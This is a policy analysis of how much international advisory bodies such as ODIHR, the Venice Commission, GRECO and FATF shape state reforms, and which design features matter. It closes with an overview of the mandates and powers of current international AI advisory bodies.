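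One example from Gomez and colleagues shows how much the ungraded recommendations matter. They looked closely at 12 places where the OSCE has a local office, in South-Eastern Europe, Moldova and Central Asia. Of the 1,772 recommendations to these places, 143 concerned the electoral system or the legal framework. ODIHR had graded 101 of them and found 42 at least partially implemented. The evaluators report this as nearly 42 percent, which is correct for the graded ones:

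42 ÷ 101 = 42%

As a share of everything ODIHR had asked for, the figure is lower:

42 ÷ 143 = 29%

Another 42 recommendations were still ungraded. The true rate could be anywhere from 29 percent, if states had carried out none of those, to 59 percent (84 out of 143), if they had carried out all of them.

The evaluators present this example under a finding that OSCE help "contributed to improved implementation". But they have no earlier rate to compare it with, and no similar group of countries that received less help. Their evidence for the OSCE's contribution comes from project documents and interviews, often with officials and organisations that had worked with it. People did at least use the advice. Election officials in several countries described ODIHR's recommendations as reference points for reform, and drafters of legal amendments in Montenegro and Kyrgyzstan regularly cited them.

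### Which recommendations states accept

States accept legal recommendations least often, although ODIHR makes more of them than of any other kind. An election commission can simplify a form or retrain its staff on its own, but a new campaign finance law needs a majority in parliament, where most members won their seats under the existing rules.

Recommendations about women, minorities and people with disabilities are a partial exception. ODIHR issued 121 of these in 11 countries, and states fully or mostly implemented only 17 percent. But of the 121, those calling for legal changes had the highest rate of full implementation, at 19 percent. Quotas for women candidates may be part of the reason, since a parliament can adopt them quickly and party leaders still choose which women to put on the list. In several states, parties placed women low on their lists or pressed them to resign once elected.

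The wording of recommendations may also matter. Election officials told Gomez and colleagues that some were too broad to act on. *If I Could I Would?* (2020), a chapter in a human rights yearbook, examined three years of ODIHR's recommendations and criticised some for unnecessarily soft language. A state can more easily claim to have "considered" a reform than to have passed it. But neither source compares how often states followed firm and soft recommendations, so it isn't clear that firmer wording would have produced more reform.

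Russia shows that a state can accept many recommendations while its elections get worse. Golos, the country's best-known independent monitoring group, checked 121 recommendations that ODIHR made after five federal elections from 2003 to 2016. More than half had not been carried out, according to EPDE's *On the implementation of recommendations from the final reports of the OSCE/ODIHR* (2017). Russia had done most on voting and counting procedures. It had at least partly carried out only 6 of the 25 recommendations on campaigning and the media.

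Russian Election Monitor's *Implementation of OSCE/ODIHR Recommendations to Russia Following 2003-2018 Federal Elections* (2021) added the recommendations from the 2018 presidential election, which brought the total to 139. Russia had fully met just over 10 percent of them and partly met somewhat more than a third. It had introduced transparent ballot boxes, written manuals for polling staff and created penalties for people who vote twice or stuff ballot boxes. ODIHR had also called for wider access for observers and fewer limits on candidates, but in 2005 Russia removed the right of independent groups to send observers to polling stations, and in April 2021 it barred people with convictions for about fifty more offences from running for office.

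Critics of the Russian government produced both counts, but they credit it with real improvements and agree on where those were. Like the count in Moldova, both counts give a new ballot box as much weight as the right to stand for office, so an uptake rate of over 40 percent, including partial steps, is very weak evidence of whether Russians could choose their government.

Russia and Belarus have since declined to invite OSCE observers to some elections. Because ODIHR grades its recommendations only when it returns, a state can keep its latest failures out of the database by not inviting observers. Any regional rate based on graded recommendations therefore probably overstates how much states reform, even though it also omits late reforms that ODIHR has not yet graded.

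### EU accession or political openness?

The differences between countries are much larger than the differences between types of recommendation. Serbia and North Macedonia have implemented more than 60 percent of ODIHR's legal recommendations, while Tajikistan and Turkmenistan have implemented none, according to Gomez and colleagues. They don't say how many recommendations each figure covers or how many ODIHR had graded, so the exact percentages warrant some caution, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

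EU accession is the obvious explanation. Serbia and North Macedonia are candidates for membership, and EU officials use ODIHR's recommendations as benchmarks in their accession reports. A candidate government that ignores a recommendation may have to explain why to the EU. Tajikistan and Turkmenistan have no prospect of joining, so their governments don't have to give the EU such explanations.

But the four countries already differed in other ways before anyone offered a reward. Serbia and North Macedonia have opposition parties that win seats and civil society groups that can campaign for a recommendation. In Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, the executive controls the election authorities and hardly any independent opposition exists. Gomez and colleagues found that across the region, countries with better Freedom House scores for political rights and civil liberties tend to implement more recommendations.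 Since the EU accepts candidates partly because they are democratic, candidates are usually more open to begin with, so comparing Serbia with Turkmenistan can't separate the effect of accession from the effect of openness.

Kyrgyzstan is the evaluation's best evidence that political openness can produce electoral reform without the reward of EU membership. It cannot join the EU, yet it adopted reforms on subjects from biometric voter identification to data protection, and its election commission regularly reviews ODIHR's recommendations with other groups in the country. The commission called the OSCE a "main partner", even though the local office has no explicit mandate to work on elections. Uptake was strongest early in the period, when Kyrgyz politics was more open. Reform slowed as politics closed, although no offer of EU membership had been made or withdrawn. This is only one country,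 however, and the people running the election commission may have mattered as much as the wider political climate.

Bosnia and Herzegovina and Albania both have competitive politics, but even modest changes there, such as better representation of women or voter education for minorities, needed sustained outside pressure. This suggests that openness isn't enough either. It counts in favour of the accession explanation, but it also shows the limits of EU influence, because governments with a real prospect of membership still resisted small reforms until outsiders insisted.

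The prospect of EU membership can also have no effect. Georgia became an EU candidate in December 2023, and within months its parliament passed the changes to the election code that the Venice Commission criticised in June 2024. By then the government cared more about staying in power than about moving towards accession.

Most plausibly, political openness determines whether anyone inside the country can take up a recommendation, and the prospect of EU accession gives governments more to lose by ignoring it. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by comparing a country's uptake of recommendations before and after it became a candidate, while its level of political freedom stayed about the same. Moldova and Ukraine, which both became candidates in June 2022, are possible cases, although the war makes Ukraine a difficult one. ODIHR's grades don't yet go back far enough to do this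 well.

### The Western Balkans project

ODIHR has spent most of its election money on observing elections and relatively little on follow-up. The OSCE's election projects cost about €78 million from 2013 to 2023, not counting observers paid for by states. Observation missions took about 80 percent of ODIHR's regular operating budget for elections. Follow-up depended mainly on extra donations, and usually took place only when a government requested it.

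The main exception is a project in the Western Balkans that began in 2017 with money from the EU and the Austrian Development Agency. ODIHR's staff comment on draft laws, join parliamentary working groups and help election commissions rewrite their regulations. They stop work when an election approaches, so that the people advising a government are not also judging its election. When parliament is deadlocked, they look for parts of a recommendation that the election commission can adopt by itself. This keeps some reform going, although ODIHR and the Venice Commission have warned that small changes are unlikely to fix an election law with serious faults.

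A mid-term evaluation of the project's second phase found that states had implemented nearly 60 percent of the assessed recommendations to some degree, but had fully implemented a much smaller share. Gomez and colleagues call the project a best practice. People who worked with it told them that its advice had kept reform moving, but also that its staff had too much work and that turning advice into law often required political pressure from the EU or others.

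We can't infer from the 60 percent figure how much the project achieved. ODIHR ran it with EU money in countries that wanted to join the EU, and most of them also had OSCE offices that worked on elections, so their uptake would probably have been above average without the project. There is also no good baseline, because ODIHR started to grade recommendations systematically in April 2018, after the project had begun. Researchers could still grade the older recommendations from those countries, which are in the database, to see whether governments acted faster after 2017. They could also compare those countries with Moldova, which wanted to join the EU too but was outside the project.

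ODIHR has been reluctant to collect the information that would make such comparisons easier. Gomez and colleagues suggested that it explore whether OSCE field offices and governments could report on reforms between elections. ODIHR refused, arguing that this would create a complex new monitoring system that the participating states would have to approve. It did agree to tell those states more about how many of its recommendations they carry out.

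## Which design features gave these bodies influence?

The people who set up an advisory body can decide who may ask it for advice, how fast it answers, how specific its recommendations are, whether its experts visit and publish, whether anybody checks later what the state did, and who the experts are. They can't decide whether a government wants reform, whether it has the votes, what those in power would lose from the reform, or whether journalists and campaigners are free to use the advice. ODIHR's influence, for example, is limited by its decision not to ask governments for reports on electoral reform between elections, which is a design choice it could reverse. It is also limited by the lack of an independent opposition in Turkmenistan, which it has no way to provide. An advisory body has partial control over whether a lender, a court or the EU backs its advice, because it can't order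 them to but can write advice that they are able to use.

### How advice reaches a decision

The simplest way these bodies influence states is by giving them information. A ministry that wants a sound law but has never written one of that type can learn what went wrong elsewhere. Cameron explains that the Venice Commission almost always describes several solutions, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. This leaves the choice to the state and saves the rapporteurs from arguing endlessly over a single European model. Such advice works best when given early, and it can work in private.

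When a government is unwilling to follow advice, the advice can still help the government's opponents, because a deputy who quotes an international panel is harder to dismiss as partisan. Cameron notes that where power is divided, a coalition partner or a president may favour one of the alternatives the Commission has proposed. But opponents can only quote a text they have seen, and they need votes or public support to do much with it. In 2020, for example, the Polish Senate had the text but lacked the votes.

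Courts can turn advice into an order, as Romania's Constitutional Court did with the criminal law, though judges usually have their own legal grounds for the same result. Governments may also act to protect their reputation, as Malan and colleagues suspected of some that requested opinions. This motive is hard to study because a minister who gives way out of embarrassment will probably offer another reason.

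Finally, someone else may attach a reward or a penalty to the advice. Poland and Hungary made their clearest concessions when this happened, but we can't tell from a few cases in two countries how much the reward mattered compared with the argument.

### Persuasion and membership conditions

Judith Kelley tested this before she studied election observers. Her *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) followed the laws on ethnic minorities that Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania passed in the 1990s. The minorities were mainly Russian speakers in Latvia and Estonia and Hungarians in Slovakia and Romania. The OSCE, the Council of Europe and the EU all pressed for more generous rules on matters such as citizenship, language and schools. Sometimes they only argued, praised and criticised. At other times the EU or the Council of Europe also told the government that membership depended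 on the change. Kelley divided this history into 64 cases, by issue and government, and coded whether each resulting policy met international standards.

The policy at least partly met the standards in 4 of the 20 cases where the organisations stayed out (20 percent) and in 23 of the 44 where they got involved (52 percent). Membership conditions accounted for most of the difference. Almost three quarters of the cases with such a condition ended in full compliance, compared with 8 percent (two cases) of those where the organisations used persuasion alone. The results of persuasion alone hardly differed from those where no organisation had intervened.

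Even where domestic opposition was strong, conditions produced a change in 7 of 12 cases. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few cases, and the 95 percent interval for that success rate is about 28 to 85 percent. In Kelley's statistical model, the chance of full compliance under strong opposition is 3 percent with persuasion alone and 57 percent when a membership condition is added.

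For example, the OSCE urged Latvia and Estonia for years to let stateless children become citizens, and neither country did. Both changed their laws after the EU made the same demand. Liia Hanni, an Estonian member of parliament, acknowledged to Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

One weakness is that the organisations chose when to impose a condition. The EU made more specific demands after 1996, as accession came closer, so earlier persuasion that took time to work may deserve some of the credit. Kelley replies that several governments resisted persuasion over successive periods and changed course only when a condition was imposed. She also found that the organisations intervened more often where opposition was strong, which should have made them look less successful. But the organisations never imposed a condition without also trying to persuade,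 so her data can't show what a condition would achieve by itself. She concludes that conditions motivated most of the changes, while the persuaders, especially the OSCE, often shaped what the new laws contained. An advisory body could also shape the content of laws, even if it has nothing to offer in return.

Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier reached a similar conclusion about EU rules more generally. Their article *Governance by conditionality* (2004) drew on case studies from many policy areas and found that candidates adopted EU rules when the conditions were credible and the domestic costs were low. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restated the reasoning as a bargaining model. In a simplified form, a government complies if

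(p₁ − p₀) × B > C

Here B is the value of the reward, C is the political cost of complying, p₁ is the chance of getting the reward after complying, and p₀ is the chance of getting it anyway. Suppose B is 100 and C is 30. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, complying raises the government's expected reward by 80, which is more than C, so it complies. If the EU seems likely to grant the reward regardless, so that p₀ rises to 0.7, complying adds only 20 and the government refuses. Governments also value a distant reward less, and vague conditions make it hard for them to know what would earn it.

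In this model, expert advice without a reward leaves B close to zero, apart from any gain in reputation. But experts can still affect the other terms by finding a version of the reform that is easier for the government to adopt and by making clear whether the government has complied. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier mention Venice Commission opinions as one way for the EU to clarify what counts as a breach of democratic standards.

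The model also predicted compliance with EU law poorly. It implied that countries would comply less after joining, since the EU could no longer withhold membership. Between 2008 and 2015, however, most of the new members had better records on single-market law than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. Its predictions were better for democracy, where the threat of sanctions is weak because other governments must agree almost unanimously to impose them.

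Larger comparisons support the view that membership matters. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries near the EU from 1988 to 2004 and found strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership in return for reform. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues that the prospect of joining the EU or NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms. EU membership is an unusually large reward, though, so these results don't show that a small grant attached to an expert opinion would do much.

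### Who asks, and when

The Venice Commission needs a request, ODIHR's observers need an invitation, and UN rapporteurs can write to any government. Comparing their uptake rates won't show which rule is best, because acting on a letter about a prisoner is very different from acting on an opinion about a constitution. Within the Venice Commission's own work, chance or selection could easily explain the small gap in uptake between opinions that states requested and those that Council of Europe bodies requested. Malan and colleagues add that implementation can be high in the few cases where a state and the Parliamentary Assembly both ask. But they have too few examples to separate the effect of the double request from that of the crisis that prompted it, such as the murder of a journalist in Malta. A government's own request doesn't guarantee that it will follow the opinion, as Poland's 2015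 request about its Constitutional Tribunal showed.

A broad right to request advice lets a court or an opposition-controlled chamber bring in outside experts when the government would rather not. The Commission had never declined a request by the time of the evaluation. The right gives a government's opponents more opportunities to seek an opinion, but it doesn't give them power over the outcome, as the requests from Mexico's electoral institute and Peru's Congress showed.

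The evidence that timing matters is stronger. A minister can change a clause before a vote without admitting a mistake, and a second chamber can still amend the bill, as the Polish Senate did in May 2024. But early advice can fail completely, as it did with Chile's Constitutional Convention, and late advice occasionally works, as when Hungary amended its law on administrative courts in 2019 before the courts had opened.

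An advisory body only partly controls whether its opinion arrives in time. It can answer quickly if its members debate less, but a parliament that passes a constitutional amendment in three weeks can act before almost any panel has responded.

### Specific advice, visits and dialogue

Recommendations need to be clear, because a government can't carry out one it doesn't understand and can easily claim to have carried out a vague one. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that clear conditions helped candidate countries adopt the EU's policy rules, though these conditions came with the promise of membership. The best example without such a promise is the UN expert's request that Afghanistan release illegally held prisoners in Kabul, because outsiders could easily check whether it had done so.

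Precise wording also makes it easier to comply without changing much, as Hungary did with campaign advertising on commercial television. An adviser can reduce this risk by stating the purpose of each recommended change. When the Commission offers several solutions, its advice can still be specific, provided that each one would solve the problem. Contradictory advice is a bigger problem. Some of Malan and colleagues' interviewees said that different parts of the Council of Europe had taken opposing positions on the same matter, which made the Commission less effective. The Commission now often writes joint opinions with other parts of the Council.

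Commission members credit dialogue most. When evaluators asked which factors had helped the Commission achieve its objectives, 81 percent of members ranked its "working method based on dialogue" first, according to Malan and colleagues. Institutional design and independence followed with 68 percent, and flexibility in dealing with national authorities with 61 percent. These figures add up to 210 percent, so members must have been able to rank more than one factor first.

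The officials, academics and campaigners who received the Commission's work gave less weight to dialogue. They most often chose the Commission's engagement with many different groups (21 percent of answers), followed by its focus on legal questions and its independence (20 percent each). Dialogue came fourth, with 17 percent. Only 66 people answered, so the order could easily have been different. When the evaluators asked what had hindered the Commission, the most common answer was political opposition, while 14 percent of answers cited its focus on legal questions without regard for politics. Members gave a similar top answer, the reluctance of national authorities.

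The members' ranking is weak evidence that dialogue causes reform. Members know how an opinion comes about, but they take part in the dialogue and would naturally like it to matter. More importantly, Malan and colleagues report that the Commission follows the same process whichever country is involved and whoever requests the opinion. If that process nearly always includes dialogue, dialogue can't explain why Moldova changed a law and Hungary did not. A researcher would need to compare similar cases with and without dialogue to measure its effect.

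People can also misremember the order of events. In Moldova's 2019 constitutional crisis, two governments claimed power, and the evaluation calls the Commission's opinion on the crisis "instrumental in the transition to a stable government". But one of the two governments resigned on 14 June, a week before the Commission adopted the opinion. The finished text therefore can't have persuaded that government to go, though news that the experts were examining the matter may have added to the pressure on it.

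Visits have somewhat better support. Piccone's interviewees considered them the UN rapporteurs' most effective tool, and he cited concrete results. But governments can refuse visits, so selection may explain part of this. Cameron says that the Venice Commission's experts try to reach the civil servants drafting the law, and that the Commission corrects its own draft if the government shows that the experts have misunderstood something. The surest benefit of this contact is probably fewer factual mistakes. Contact can't overcome a decision the government has already made, as Hungary's "Stop Soros" law showed.

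### Publishing the advice and checking the result

Publication matters most to people outside the government. People interviewed by Malan and colleagues wanted the Commission to translate more of its opinions, especially where the authorities were reluctant to act, because the public in many countries reads neither English nor French. However, no one has compared published and confidential opinions, and the Commission sometimes shares a preliminary text in private. A body can advise privately first and publish later, as long as the government can't block publication.

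Once the advice is public, someone can check what the state did about it. The strongest example from the UN is a six-year campaign in Northern Ireland, where British Irish Rights Watch did the follow-up rather than the UN. Some people told evaluators that the Venice Commission would exceed its advisory role by checking on states, and that this job belonged to the Parliamentary Assembly or the Committee of Ministers. In February 2022 the Commission's secretariat replied that it had accepted, or was actively considering, all of the evaluation's recommendations. The Commission began issuing follow-up opinions that December.

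A neighbouring body, the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), has checked on states for much longer. The Council of Europe set it up in 1999. GRECO sends evaluators from other member states to each country and issues recommendations. The government must report back, normally within 18 months, and GRECO then grades each recommendation as implemented, partly implemented or not implemented. Its members' records are therefore a test of whether this kind of follow-up is enough to produce reform.

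A statistical comparison of how 46 countries responded to GRECO's recommendations on the transparency of party funding concluded that governments failed to comply mainly because they were unwilling to bear the high domestic costs of changing their rules. Right-of-centre cabinets complied less on average. Recommendations that reduced the privileges of parties in parliament fared about the same as the rest, so the costs that mattered may have had more to do with how far a country's existing rules were from what GRECO recommended.

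Sweden fits that explanation. GRECO's pressure contributed to a significant, though far from radical, reform of party funding there, but not in Denmark or the United Kingdom, according to ELIAMEP, a Greek research institute. Sweden's parties already had voluntary rules, so they had less to change. Elsewhere GRECO was not the only influence. Walecki, in *The Europeanization of Political Parties*, finds that the process of joining the EU was particularly important for party-funding rules in Latvia, Poland, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Romania.

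GRECO's experience suggests that regular grading can help states adopt a reform that is already feasible, but rarely persuades them to accept an expensive one. But an advisory body also needs records to learn which of its recommendations worked.

### Who appoints the experts

The Venice Commission depends on its members' independence, yet governments choose them. Its statute requires members to be eminent experts in democratic institutions, law or political science, but no one checks whether appointees qualify. Adam Bodnar and the legal scholar Laurent Pech describe the consequences in Verfassungsblog's *Immunising the Venice Commission Against Autocratic Contamination* (2026).

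Hanna Suchocka, a former prime minister and respected constitutional lawyer, had been Poland's member of the Commission since 1991. In April 2016, a month after the Commission criticised the law on the Constitutional Tribunal, the PiS government declined to reappoint her. The Commission made her its honorary president. The government replaced her with Bogusław Banaszak, a law professor who supported its changes to the Tribunal and that July co-wrote a report attacking both the Tribunal and the Commission. It chose Mariusz Muszyński, one of the judges PiS had elected to the Tribunal's disputed seats, as Banaszak's substitute. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2021 that Muszyński's appointment to the Tribunal had seriously breached the law. He remained on the Commission until his term ended in 2022.

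Banaszak died in January 2018, and the government replaced him with Marcin Warchoł, its deputy justice minister. One of the two authors wrote to the Commission's president, Gianni Buquicchio, in July 2018 and January 2020. Buquicchio conceded in his first reply that "some recent appointments" raised questions, but said that member states had to ensure their appointees were suitable and that the Commission had no procedure for excluding anyone. He gave much the same answer the second time.

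The next pair had similar problems. Joanna Lemańska presided over a chamber of Poland's Supreme Court that European judges had found was not a lawful court. Justyn Piskorski sat on the Constitutional Tribunal in a disputed seat whose previous occupant had died. Their terms on the Commission were due to end in March 2026. Orbán's majority had made Hungary's András Zs. Varga president of the Kúria, and in December 2021 his colleagues on the Commission re-elected him vice-chair of its sub-commission on constitutional justice.

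Bodnar and Pech want a panel to vet nominees, like the one that assesses candidates for the EU's Court of Justice. Some people interviewed for the 2022 evaluation had proposed a milder version, a panel that would give governments confidential, non-binding advice on their nominees. Bodnar and Pech also want the Commission to enforce its code of conduct, and to suspend members automatically if a European court finds that they hold an unlawful appointment or belong to a body that is not a lawful court. They recommend that states choose nominees through open competitions, which Poland had already used to select candidates for the European Court of Human Rights and the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee.

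Julian Scholtes, commenting under the article, accepted that the problem was significant but thought the Commission could contain it. He noted that it predated the Polish and Hungarian cases, since the Commission had long included members from autocracies, including Russia until 2022. A majority of members elects the president, and the president appoints the rapporteurs who draft each opinion, so members can keep compromised colleagues away from the drafting as long as enough of them are independent. As far as Scholtes knew, neither Banaszak nor Warchoł had ever been a rapporteur, though Varga had. He added that changing the statute would need a two-thirds majority of Council of Europe governments, so critics should address the governments. Pech answered that the Commission could enforce its existing code, and mention the court rulings against its members on its website, without anyone's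 permission.

The Commission's work on Poland fits Scholtes's argument, because it kept publishing severe opinions while the government's appointees sat in the plenary. Cameron, himself a member, says that colleagues who take instructions have had only limited influence. But the safeguard would fail if many governments began to appoint loyalists, because a majority of members could then elect a president who chose rapporteurs to suit them. Varga's case also shows that the president doesn't always keep such members out of the drafting. Even when they have little influence on opinions, their presence damages the Commission's reputation. The Commission is less credible in telling states to obey European courts if it overlooks those courts' rulings about its own members, and a government that dislikes an opinion can use the membership list to discredit it.

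It is harder to say how much independence adds to a body's influence. UN rapporteurs are independent, yet governments leave about half of their letters unanswered. Independence probably matters more for institutions that want to rely on the advice, since EU officials would gain little by citing a panel that the accused government could plausibly describe as the EU's own.

### When others supply the penalty

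Two institutions can build such reliance into the way they work together. In Cameron's account, the Venice Commission identifies a fault in a country's courts or administration, and the European Commission then offers money to repair it. The European Commission may later suggest that the state ask the Venice Commission whether the repair was adequate, and it often pays for that opinion too. The Venice Commission cost only about €4 million a year when Cameron wrote. Some of the people Malan and colleagues consulted said that opinions used in this way were soft law in name but hard law in practice. Cameron doubts that the Venice Commission can have the same influence in countries without close links to the EU, and its experience in Latin America partly supports his view.

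The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that non-binding recommendations can have considerable influence when private firms act on them. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later added the financing of terrorism. None of its 40 recommendations is legally binding. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work. Three times a year, the FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a "black list" of those it considers high-risk. Banks then look more closely at transactions with listed countries, or stop handling them, because they fear fines and losses. A government must complete an agreed action plan and let assessors confirm the results on site to leave the grey list.

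Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that being listed by FATF led governments to criminalise terrorist financing in line with its standards, and attributed much of this to pressure from banks and investors. It is less certain how much money listed countries lose. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. An earlier study by Olga Balakina and colleagues, *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), found that listing had no general effect on bank flows. A government may still act because it expects to lose money, even if the average loss is small.

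FATF combines several features that the other bodies have separately, including precise standards, visits, regular follow-up and publication. GRECO combines them too, but investors have much less reason to react to a poor grade on party funding. The comparison suggests that financial consequences explain most of the difference in influence, although the two bodies also deal with different subjects. FATF has influence without having independent members, since governments run it and decide together which countries to list.

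Advice as influential as FATF's can do real harm if it is badly worded. Some governments used FATF's recommendation on charities as a reason to restrict organisations they disliked, and FATF had to revise the text.

### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

The grades in the table show how much confidence the evidence supports that a feature makes a state more likely to change what it does. High confidence requires a comparison between similar cases with and without the feature, supported by other kinds of evidence. Moderate confidence means that individual cases are convincing but good comparisons are missing. Low confidence means that the evidence is mainly participants' opinions, or that selection effects could explain it. A feature with a low grade may still be worth having for other reasons, such as accuracy or fairness.

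| Feature | Who controls it | Strongest evidence | Counterexample | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by a body with money or legal power | Mostly the other body | Kelley's comparison of persuasion with and without membership conditions | Georgia changed its election code against advice soon after becoming an EU candidate | High for large rewards, moderate for small ones |
| Advice before adoption | The advisers set their own speed; the government sets the date of the vote | The Polish Senate amended a bill within weeks of an urgent opinion in 2024 | Chile's Convention had early advice and kept its detailed text | Moderate |
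| Specific recommendations | The advisers | Afghanistan released 534 prisoners whom a UN expert had identified | Hungary allowed campaign advertising on terms that kept it off the air | Moderate |
| Recorded follow-up | The advisers and their funders | Sweden reformed party funding under pressure from GRECO | Denmark and the United Kingdom had the same follow-up without the same result | Low to moderate |
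| Publication | The advisers, if their rules allow it | FATF's public lists prompted new laws, with banks and investors adding pressure | PiS ignored the main points of published opinions for years | Low without outside penalties |
| Visits and dialogue | Shared, since the government must cooperate | Piccone's interviews and examples from UN country visits | Hungary passed "Stop Soros" two days after talks with the Commission | Low |
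| Independent membership | Governments appoint; the Commission's president chooses rapporteurs | EU institutions rely on Venice Commission opinions | FATF has great influence although governments run it | Low for direct effects |
| A request from the state itself | The founders set the rules; the state decides whether to ask | States followed 23 percent of opinions they requested and 17 percent of those requested by Council of Europe bodies | Poland's president signed the 2015 Tribunal law before the opinion arrived | Low |

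## What can today's international AI advisory bodies do?

Of the international bodies that advise governments on AI, only the EU's scientific panel has a formal procedure for sending warnings about a particular AI model to an authority that can act against its developer. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report summarise research. A network of government institutes tests models and compares methods, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty has a follow-up body made up of governments. None of these bodies has a procedure for reviewing a country's AI law clause by clause, the way the Venice Commission reviews election codes.

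### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends candidates, and the Assembly appoints them.

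No more than two of the panel's members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The first 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Most UN member states therefore have no national on the panel, whereas every member state of the Venice Commission appoints its own expert. The panel's arrangement makes it harder for one government to place a loyalist on it, but may also give governments without a national on the panel less interest in its results.

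The panel's main task is to write an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and draw on existing research. It can also write shorter briefs on particular themes when it thinks they are needed, but no state has a right to demand one. The resolution gives the panel no power to inspect a model, obtain a company's documents or visit a country, and it excludes military uses of AI from the panel's work.

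The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, having first met on 3 March. It warned that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they have too little evidence now, but if they wait for more it may be too late to intervene. It found over 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but little evidence of how well they work. It also reported that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they can't inspect. The panel has no right to inspect those systems either.

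The report comes close to giving advice in a few places. The panel called structured dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical", and described a UN platform for it as one promising option. But it did not ask any particular state to change a particular law. A researcher couldn't calculate an uptake rate for this report, because it contains no recommendation specific enough to code as implemented or ignored.

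Later work may be more specific. The panel plans a brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness, which would be hard to write without comparing the laws of named countries. It also says it is ready to take on tasks that member states give it. But if states asked it to assess one country's approach, the ban on prescriptive reports would still stop it from saying what that country should do.

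The panel's co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. They also present the panel's annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments, companies, researchers and others for up to two days. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments don't have to reply to the report at these meetings. The president of the General Assembly appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs, who write a summary of the discussion.

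The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will also consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel continues, possibly before the first members complete their three-year terms. The panel will therefore be working on its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, while governments are considering its future.

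Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that panels like the UN's need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that they lose authority if they can't keep the two in balance.

Money is another possible source of pressure. The panel's secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Candidates for the panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must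 keep their disclosures up to date, but a conflict does not automatically disqualify anyone. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but they give a government that dislikes the findings an easy way to dismiss them, as the Venice Commission's membership did for officials in Poland.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around a hundred experts contributed to each.

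The International AI Safety Report surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. It does not recommend policies. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate representatives to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what goes in. They may describe a named company's model when published research covers it, but they have no procedure for investigating one and no right to information that its developer keeps private. Governments do not have to respond to the report.

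When the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report agree, they are partly repeating the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its "evidence dilemma". The overlap probably saves effort and avoids needless contradictions.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report differ more in legal status than in content. The panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, fixed terms and a meeting at which it must present its work. The report depends on continued government support, so governments could end it without repealing anything.

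### The network of government institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced AI after the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name more exactly describes their joint work, which is mainly developing and comparing testing methods.

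The network itself has no legal powers, so it can't require a company to hand over a model. Its members are government bodies, not independent experts. They have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models, for example in different languages, to find out why their results differ. These exercises can help a government judge whether a test result is reliable, but they don't produce advice on how to respond to it.

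Individual institutes can go further and evaluate a particular company's models. In September 2025 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download the models, so the institute did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. Institutes usually test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI this way in 2024.

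Like a Venice Commission opinion, this kind of evaluation deals with a specific case. But an American agency that judges a Chinese company's product speaks for one government, and other governments may reasonably suspect it of promoting American firms. A joint evaluation by all ten members would be harder to dismiss for that reason, although China is not a member.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of companies that provide AI systems or general-purpose models, a stricter rule than the UN panel's duty to disclose conflicts. They may not take instructions from anyone.

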